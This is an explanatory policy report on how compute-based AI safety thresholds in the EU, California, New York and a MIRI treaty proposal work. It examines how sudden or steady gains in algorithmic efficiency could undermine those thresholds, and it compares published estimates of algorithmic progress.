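# Anticipating technical breakthroughs that would undermine compute-based AI safety rules

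## What compute-based AI rules assume

Most governments that have legislated on the most powerful AI models identify them by the amount of calculation used in training. A developer that uses more than a set amount to train a model must notify an authority, publish safety documents or report accidents. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, this is the most common legal definition of a "frontier" model, meaning one at the leading edge of the field. The method works only while the amount of calculation remains a fair guide to what a model can do. A more efficient algorithm, or a new way of using computing power, could make it a poor guide.

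### The basic terms

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and raising the exponent by one (an "order of magnitude") means ten times more. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would be the speedometer reading. The two are easy to confuse, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, describes the unit in these thresholds as operations per second.

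For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of running comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips working flat out for a year. (Real runs fall short of peak speed, and newer chips are faster.)

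Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, runs the model through a large amount of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit that data. The shorter stages that follow are fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, whether for a user or as part of further training. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

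Rule-makers must choose whether to count the later training stages toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because researchers had fitted their formulas to it and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Lawmakers have chosen a wider count. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the wording. The official EU text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training, and a recital to the law extends this to fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The wider count will stay useful for longer if developers move more of their effort into the later stages.

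The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or size grows. In its simplest form such a law reads

L(C) = E + k · C^(−a)

where L is the model's error on text it has not seen, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose a is 0.05. Then ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable error, and the next 11% costs ten times more again. That is why thresholds come in powers of ten.

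However, a model's score on a particular skill can jump even when its overall error falls smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* replies that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a regulator cannot use a smooth error curve to predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

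### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, but they can't test that until the model is finished. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and risk estimates are better proxies for danger than compute is, but they still prefer compute as an initial filter because officials can apply it early and cheaply. A developer has to budget for chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Afterwards, the company that rented out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally get a weaker model.

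Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and small companies. California's legislature stated that aim in its findings. The statute directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

Heim and Koessler and the law-journal article both argue that the threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with the developer's obligations then based on other evidence. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because the model doesn't trigger closer scrutiny and may never receive it.

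### The thresholds in December 2026

The table's figures for the EU, California and New York come from the legal texts. Those for the executive order come from Heim and Koessler, and those for the treaty come from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The treaty is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

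| Rule | Training compute | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the government, shared safety-test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; safety frameworks from the largest firms | In force |
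| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to California's duties, with faster incident reports | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Declaration, approval and oversight | Proposal |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first to set such a threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but the figure stayed in use, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in later state bills to the order. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the figure and notes that no model on the market had reached it in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025.

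The EU rule is the most flexible of those in force. Crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption, which a developer may rebut by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, and it has the power to amend the figure. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to the figure. Commission guidelines use a much lower number, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

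California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must produce transparency reports and incident reports, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the choice of which companies to cover as something the state is still settling as it implements the law.

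New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), signed a substantially rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. The original act also covered distilled models, smaller ones that learn by imitating a larger model's output, but the rewrite dropped them. Illinois has since adopted the same 10^26 definition in an act its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Many of that act's duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

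Congress could override the state thresholds before any technical change undermines them. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Five assumptions

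These rules differ in severity, from paperwork to prohibition, but they lean on the same beliefs about how AI development works.

1. Capability tracks training compute. A threshold sorts models by what went into them, so it sorts them by danger only if similar compute buys similar ability, whoever the developer is and whatever the method. Distillation is an obvious exception, since a distilled model inherits much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

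2. Dangerous training needs large, visible clusters. A cluster is a mass of linked chips, usually in a data centre, and the 2023 order required companies to report clusters above a certain speed as well as training runs. The demand on visibility varies enormously with the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy thousands of A100s for months. MIRI's monitoring line of 10^22 comes to about 53 chip-weeks, which is eight A100s running at full speed for under seven weeks.

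3. Training matters more than inference. None of the rules in the table counts the computation a model spends on answering its users. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that this computation can replace training up to a point. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens (word fragments) to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,300. That is some fourteen times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the article itself gives 1.4. Gains also flatten out as the token budget grows, so training compute still sets a ceiling in these data.

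4. Few actors can reach the frontier. An oversight office can read the safety frameworks of five companies more easily than those of two hundred. In October 2025 Carnegie Endowment (2025) could still report that only a few models exceeded 10^26, but Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Cost is one reason. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review article, cites a forecast that a run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. California's legislature saw the problem coming, and its findings warn that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk.

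5. Change is gradual enough to see and answer. Heim and Koessler grant that better algorithms weaken the tie between a given threshold and a given level of risk, and then suggest that this "might occur gradually rather than abruptly". The provisions for revising thresholds depend on it. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027 and the rest follow yearly, so a new method that arrived and spread in between would meet the old number.

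The assumptions can fail separately. If someone found a training method that needed a thousandth of the compute, assumptions 2 and 4 would both be in doubt, because a modest cluster would be enough and many more groups could afford one. Assumption 1 might still hold in a different form. More compute could still produce more ability under the new method, but the relationship between the two would change, and a threshold calibrated to the old relationship would be wrong. Assumption 5 is especially important because, while it holds, officials have time to respond to a failure of the other four by moving the threshold or adding a second test.

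### Steady progress, paradigm shifts and surprise

Most improvement in AI methods is steady. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two and a half years. A fixed compute threshold in a statute will therefore become outdated, but lawmakers can predict roughly when.

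Here, a paradigm shift means a technical change that makes a core assumption of a rule false, as opposed to steady improvement along a known trend. A tenfold gain in efficiency that arrives on schedule would not disrupt planning, but a smaller gain could if it came from moving the important work out of training and into inference. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since years of cheaper chips could falsify assumption 4 without any breakthrough, but someone extending the trend could have predicted roughly when that would happen.

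Whether a shift comes as a surprise depends on who expected it. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin published in May 2026, counts a technological development as a strategic surprise if it unexpectedly overturns the main assumptions behind existing plans, changes an area of strategic importance and so calls for a major response. On the paper's account, the person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area, though researchers may have expected the development for years. The paper's leading example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most of the AI research community.

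Requiring a major response introduces some discretion, as Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge, because policymakers partly decide which events deserve one. It also means that the same technical event can be a strategic surprise for a regulator whose threshold only a legislature can change, but require only a routine adjustment from a regulator with the power and a plan to change it.

In their framework, a surprise does not have to involve a new idea, either. It can be a matter of timing, as in their example of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The USSR tested it in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had estimated, although the United States had shown in 1945 that such a bomb was possible. A much cheaper training method could also surprise regulators by arriving early, even if they all expected it eventually.

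## How a jump in efficiency changes what a compute threshold catches

A compute threshold set in law stays fixed while the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. How much this weakens the rule depends on how fast that amount falls, whether it falls steadily or in one step, and whether a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones.

### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

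Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. The factor can differ between a small run and a huge one, so it makes sense to write it as a function, f(C), where C is the compute a developer spends using the new method. Spending C on the new method gives the same error as spending f(C) times as much on the old one:

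L_new(C) = L_old(f(C) · C)

Suppose f is 3 at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the removable error under the old method falls in a straight line as compute grows, and the new method's line is parallel and further left. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given error by the same factor for everyone, from a student with one chip to a company with a hundred thousand.

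A hypothetical method with f(C) = (C/10^20)^0.3 is no better than the old method at 10^20 FLOP, but its gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute above that. This changes the slope of the scaling law L(C) = E + k · C^(−a) by making the exponent a 1.3 times larger. If a was 0.05, ten times the compute now removes about 14% of the removable error instead of 11%. A university group spending 10^21 FLOP gets a twofold gain, while a company spending 10^26 FLOP gets a 63-fold gain.

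Some of the most important real improvements seem to have brought larger gains at larger scales. After 2017 the Transformer, the design behind most language models since, displaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the two at several scales in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises their results as a gain of about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, which extrapolates to about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls such methods compute-dependent, and those with a constant f compute-independent.

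A breakthrough is harder to spot early if f grows with scale. A laboratory that tried the Transformer only at 10^15 FLOP would have reported a sixfold gain and missed most of its importance. A gain that shrank with scale would be worse for the threshold itself. If a method multiplied effective compute by a thousand at 10^22 FLOP but gave no gain at 10^26, the models that developers already report would stay the same, while a small cluster could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the old method. A method that lowers E, the error that no amount of compute removes, can reach results that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, and for those results f has no finite value.

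### How long a threshold lasts

The simplest case to calculate is a parallel shift that continues year after year. Let g be the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, and suppose a developer first reaches some dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP. After t years the same capability needs 10^26 / g^t. It drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once g^t exceeds 10, which takes

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

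*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula across that range and to MIRI's two proposed limits.

| Capability first reached at 10^26 becomes trainable at | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU presumption of systemic risk) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.56 years |
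| 10^24 (MIRI's proposed prohibition) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^22 (MIRI's proposed monitoring line) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

These figures are the most warning a regulator could get. The capability first appears in a model that the rule covers, so the developer has to evaluate the model and report on it. Officials can then lower the threshold before others reproduce the capability with too little compute to be covered. With yearly reviews, they would have two chances to do this in the EU's case if g is 3. If g is 60, they would have less than seven months, possibly without a review in that time. Any time spent on testing reduces the time left to act.

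California and New York have a smaller margin because their threshold is 10^26. If a capability first appears at exactly that level, a slightly more efficient model with the same capability will fall below the threshold. If it first appears at 5 × 10^26, the compute needed to reach it would stay above the threshold for about a year and a half at g = 3, or under five months at g = 60.

A one-time hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. This puts the capability below the EU threshold as soon as the method works, and regulators could not have predicted this from the trend. They have only as long to respond as developers take to learn of the method and start using it, and no formula can calculate that time. If a small group finds the method first, the capability may never appear in a model above the threshold.

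The faster efficiency normally improves, the less unusual such a jump would be. A hundredfold gain equals 4.2 years of ordinary progress at g = 3, but 1.1 years at g = 60. So if the highest estimates are right, a regulator that can keep up with the trend must already have much of the speed it would need to respond to a jump.

### Wider access and higher performance

Cheaper training lets more people reach an existing capability and lets the richest developers reach greater ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. In the paper's model, developers spend money on compute, which algorithms turn into performance. Cheaper chips or better algorithms therefore lower the cost of a given level of performance and raise the performance a given budget can buy. The paper's example of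 the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

After a uniform hundredfold gain in efficiency, a group with a budget of 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^26, and a company with a budget of 10^26 can do what would have taken 10^28. The company still has a hundred times as much compute as the group. Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that smaller companies and eventually individuals will follow.

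The order does not hold where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from better methods while everyone else catches up. The order can also fail for specialised models. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help people develop bioweapons. A company that publishes its model's parameters also gives away the capability, however much compute the training took.

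The type of danger determines which of the two effects should worry a regulator more. In cybersecurity, the danger depends partly on the gap between the attacker's model and the defender's, because a defender with a stronger model may find and repair a flaw before an attacker with a weaker one can exploit it. A rule that covers frontier models therefore addresses much of the danger, provided that someone builds the defences and has permission to run them on the networks at risk.

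For biological weapons, the danger may depend more on a model's absolute capability than on how it compares with the frontier. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. The capability to design such agents stays dangerous as more groups acquire it, and it becomes harder to police. To keep covering it, a threshold would have to fall at the rate g while the compute used at the frontier rises, so a single threshold can't track both.

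### The dispute over fixed thresholds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. The best-known case against fixed thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the model developer Cohere. She calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

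Much of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the thresholds count training compute, not parameters, and a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one. But the comparisons do show how much a model can gain from better data and later training stages.

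Her argument about architecture bears more directly on sudden change. She writes that a new design can alter the relationship between compute and performance, as happened in image recognition around 2012 and in language with the Transformer, and make any existing threshold irrelevant. She expects it to happen again because current networks learn inefficiently. Training typically shows them every example equally often and minimises their average error, so rare facts take a great deal of extra training, and much of the gain from scaling is in learning this small set of facts. This is a good reason to think large savings are possible, but it gives little indication of when anyone will find them.

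Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which they see as only a first filter. This answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, but not the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. On the second complaint, they rely on their expectation that change will be gradual. They also suggest a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future improvements in the later stages of training. A tenfold buffer corresponds to the top row of the table, so it would last between seven months and two years under a steady trend, but a hundredfold jump would exceed it.

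The main evidence for compute thresholds is that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, as *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, points out. If that continues, new dangers will probably appear first in the models regulators already watch.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent, much as the EU sets its poverty-risk line at 60% of median income rather than at a fixed sum in euros. This works well for a steady trend, but how well it handles a jump depends on what the index measures. A ranking by compute alone would still miss the surprising model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A ranking that included test results could catch it, but only after training,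 so regulators would lose the early notice that made compute attractive as a measure. And if a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models, a fixed percentage is the wrong rule, because it would cover the same share of models however many of them had become dangerous.

Regulators could instead count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. In principle this corrects for f. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it in 2024 because researchers had no agreed way to measure it, nobody could know the figure before training, and publishing it might expose a company's secret methods. They also point out that lowering the ordinary compute threshold keeps models with a given capability covered as efficiency improves, but brings in start-ups and academics. Raising the threshold spares those groups but leaves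 out some models with that capability.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommends that lawmakers allow for changing the metric as well as the threshold value. If efficiency improves equally across all methods, compute remains a good measure and only the value is outdated. But if two methods with very different efficiency are in use at the same time, no single compute threshold sorts their models correctly.

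Another criticism, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds hasten their own decline by giving developers one more reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small for now, because the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP already gives companies ample reason to economise. A ban would give companies a much stronger incentive than a reporting duty.

### What a government could reverse

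Barnett considers that harder case, in which states ban training above a threshold and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Such a ban works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and every model that someone can train below the threshold is safe. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to impose the ban, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

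| Pathway | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
| New paradigms and inference scaling | Almost impossible |
| Development or release of catastrophically dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Training spread across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Losing track of existing chips | Difficult |
| Refusal of international verification | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and his institute wants a halt. Still, the general pattern follows from how chips differ from algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that controlling chips is appealing because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Officials can find and seize a smuggled chip, but they cannot recall a method that thousands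 of researchers have read.

The knowledge behind an efficiency gain can't be withdrawn, but a government can still respond by lowering its threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. Each step costs more and is more intrusive than the last, and at some point it stops being practical. Barnett's example is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics chip. The pathways also make one another worse, because the more untracked chips there are, the more people can do with an efficient algorithm outside the monitored centres.

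Barnett sees no clear "points of no return" by which a government could judge how much time it had left, and concludes that it should act early. His main proposals are to track chips, keep their production concentrated and develop ways to monitor them. These measures help when efficiency improves steadily, because they let officials detect smaller clusters, but they would help much less against a method that needed hardly any hardware.

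### Byrnes's low-compute argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects such a method. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does. He thinks large language models (LLMs) will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially everything, but that a different kind of algorithm will.

His evidence is the human brain. In his view, the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about a hundred million similar units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used that same design to invent farming, science and computers. So a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, and nobody has worked out what it is. Since different algorithms have different scaling curves, the curves for LLMs can't be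 used to estimate how much compute this one would need to run.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this type would need about one gaming graphics chip to train and to run. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. No training run had passed 10^25 FLOP before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so his estimate implies less than 10^22 FLOP, below even MIRI's monitoring line. Tens of thousands of actors could then train such a system, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only marginally. He also expects that going from a stage where the new approach looks unimpressive to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. If so, even someone watching the right researchers would have little warning.

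The essay doesn't defend its compute figure, which rests on the writer's views about what the brain computes. But the conclusion about existing laws holds even with a higher figure. A reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP as a rough estimate of what a human brain computes in a lifetime, and puts the price of that much compute at around $200,000. That amount of compute is about a thirtieth of what triggers the EU's presumption and less than a three-hundredth of the threshold in California's law, though it is above MIRI's monitoring threshold.

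It is a separate question whether anyone will find the algorithm, and find it suddenly. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. His counterexamples include nuclear chain reactions and wheeled suitcases, and he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs take a great deal of work to find but still look elegant afterwards. He rejects the objection that LLMs will discover the new paradigm by themselves, because he expects them to be one more helpful research tool.

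Other replies on LessWrong dispute the premise. One commenter notes that several rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the Transformer without substantially beating it, and takes this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another answers that the whole current approach could have this bottleneck, in which case the rivals' failure isn't evidence about an algorithm outside it. Efficient learning is possible, since the brain does it, but researchers may still be far from achieving it.

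### Would a new paradigm also reward scale?

Even if all of this is true, a defender of thresholds can reply that whoever has the most compute will also gain the most from the new method. Past breakthroughs support this reply. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, as Byrnes himself accepts in a later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. So did the advantage of the 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Forethought puts its gain over the earlier recipe at roughly nothing at 10^20 FLOP and tenfold or more at the frontier. Both changes increased what developers got from the largest training runs, so a rule aimed at those runs would still have covered the right ones.

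The reply is right about how models rank, but a method that improves with every extra chip can still undermine the threshold by reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability. The hypothetical method with f(C) = (C/10^20)^0.3 gains more from added compute than the one it replaces, yet it also lets a developer match an old 10^26 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. This may be tolerable if the danger depends on how far a model is ahead of defenders, since they have advanced as well. But if a fixed level of capability is dangerous whatever defenders have, the threshold has failed, even though the largest models are still the best.

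The reply also depends on the largest developers getting the method at least as early as anyone else. Pilz and colleagues think this likely, because such companies hire many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. But a discovery does not always require a giant cluster. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer used amounts of data and compute similar to what was already available. If a small group made the next such discovery and kept it secret, the large companies could not use their extra chips on it until they found it themselves. In the meantime, the most dangerous model might be one that no threshold covered.

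## Measurements of algorithmic progress

How long a compute threshold remains effective depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Some researchers estimate g by comparing released models, and others train old and new designs side by side under controlled conditions. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. The compute needed for a capability would take 24 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at the lowest estimate, and less than five months at the highest.

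### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they recorded the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the error on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both count for more as the years pass:

L = A / (N · e^(n·t))^α + B / (D · e^(d·t))^β

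Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and t is the time in years. The rates of improvement are n and d, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding n and d gives the rate of improvement for compute. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of a little under three each year.

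Extrapolating that pace from 2014 to 2023 gives the study's best-known number, a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and his co-authors point out that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The yearly figure is also uncertain. The original 95% interval works out at about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of the evidence for policymakers, gives a similar range of two to six. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports a later calculation with updated data that widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

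The formula assumes smooth progress, because e^(n·t) grows by the same factor every year, so it would average a sudden breakthrough into the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues compared the pace before and after several cut-off years and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They don't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, because the test has little statistical power, and they warn that their method can't reliably measure a single innovation. Even with six years of hindsight, then, it is hard to identify the largest change of the period with this kind of analysis.

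Another problem is that the formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers first learn how good their methods are, say from small experiments, and then decide how much data and compute to use. If a company with excellent methods uses only a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, the formula will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also use the most data, the error is reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

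There is some evidence for the first. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, which measures how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so it could be nine times too high. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine reduces a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year. At that pace, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take 19 years instead of two. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways, but Ho accepts that it could be devastating for his result.

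Newer studies measure benchmark performance instead of prediction error, and most give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. The estimate depends heavily on how much a given increase in compute raises capability, and it ranges from 1 to 50 according to which family of models is used to calculate that effect.

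MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the most directly relevant to thresholds. It measures "catch-up", the yearly fall in the training compute that later developers need to match an existing capability. For each capability level, it finds the models that successively set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level, then fits a line through them. For 2023 to 2025, the median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

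Critics object that the result depends on where each line starts. Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were among the first models at their levels, and both reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor looks like a breakthrough. Ho gives an extreme case from the same type of analysis: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or 244 million. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the figure of 60 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so those two models account for only part of the high estimate. The objection also matters less to a regulator than to someone studying algorithms, because if a wasteful model is the first to reach a dangerous capability, rivals can reproduce it with far less compute soon afterwards.

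The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the capability level chosen. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that choosing an easy rather than a difficult performance target could change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to late 2025. They then looked only at open models, which face more competition and so sell closer to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about threefold a year for better algorithms. This matches the 2024 estimate, but it measures the cost of running a model, while a compute threshold counts the compute used to train one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall to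 distillation from ever better large models.

From this evidence, Ho guesses that g is about 10 once later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might change with the day. He trusts the general size more than any particular number, because several methods show the compute requirement falling several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies that the requirement fell two- to fivefold a year. Under Ho's interval, a capability first reached at 10^26 FLOP would take between seven months and 3.3 years to fall below the EU's threshold. The past rate may not continue, since METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports credible claims that AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress but can't tell by how much.

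| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (recalculated) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up in training compute, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model, after hardware | About 3-fold | None given |
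| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training compute, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Rebuilding the old models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments to investigate what would have happened if a developer had kept the old method and spent more, which studies of released models can't show. The MIT team began with ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a model, or put back its older version, and measure how much extra compute the model then needs to reach the same error.

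The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a new activation function gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of each training step made almost no difference.

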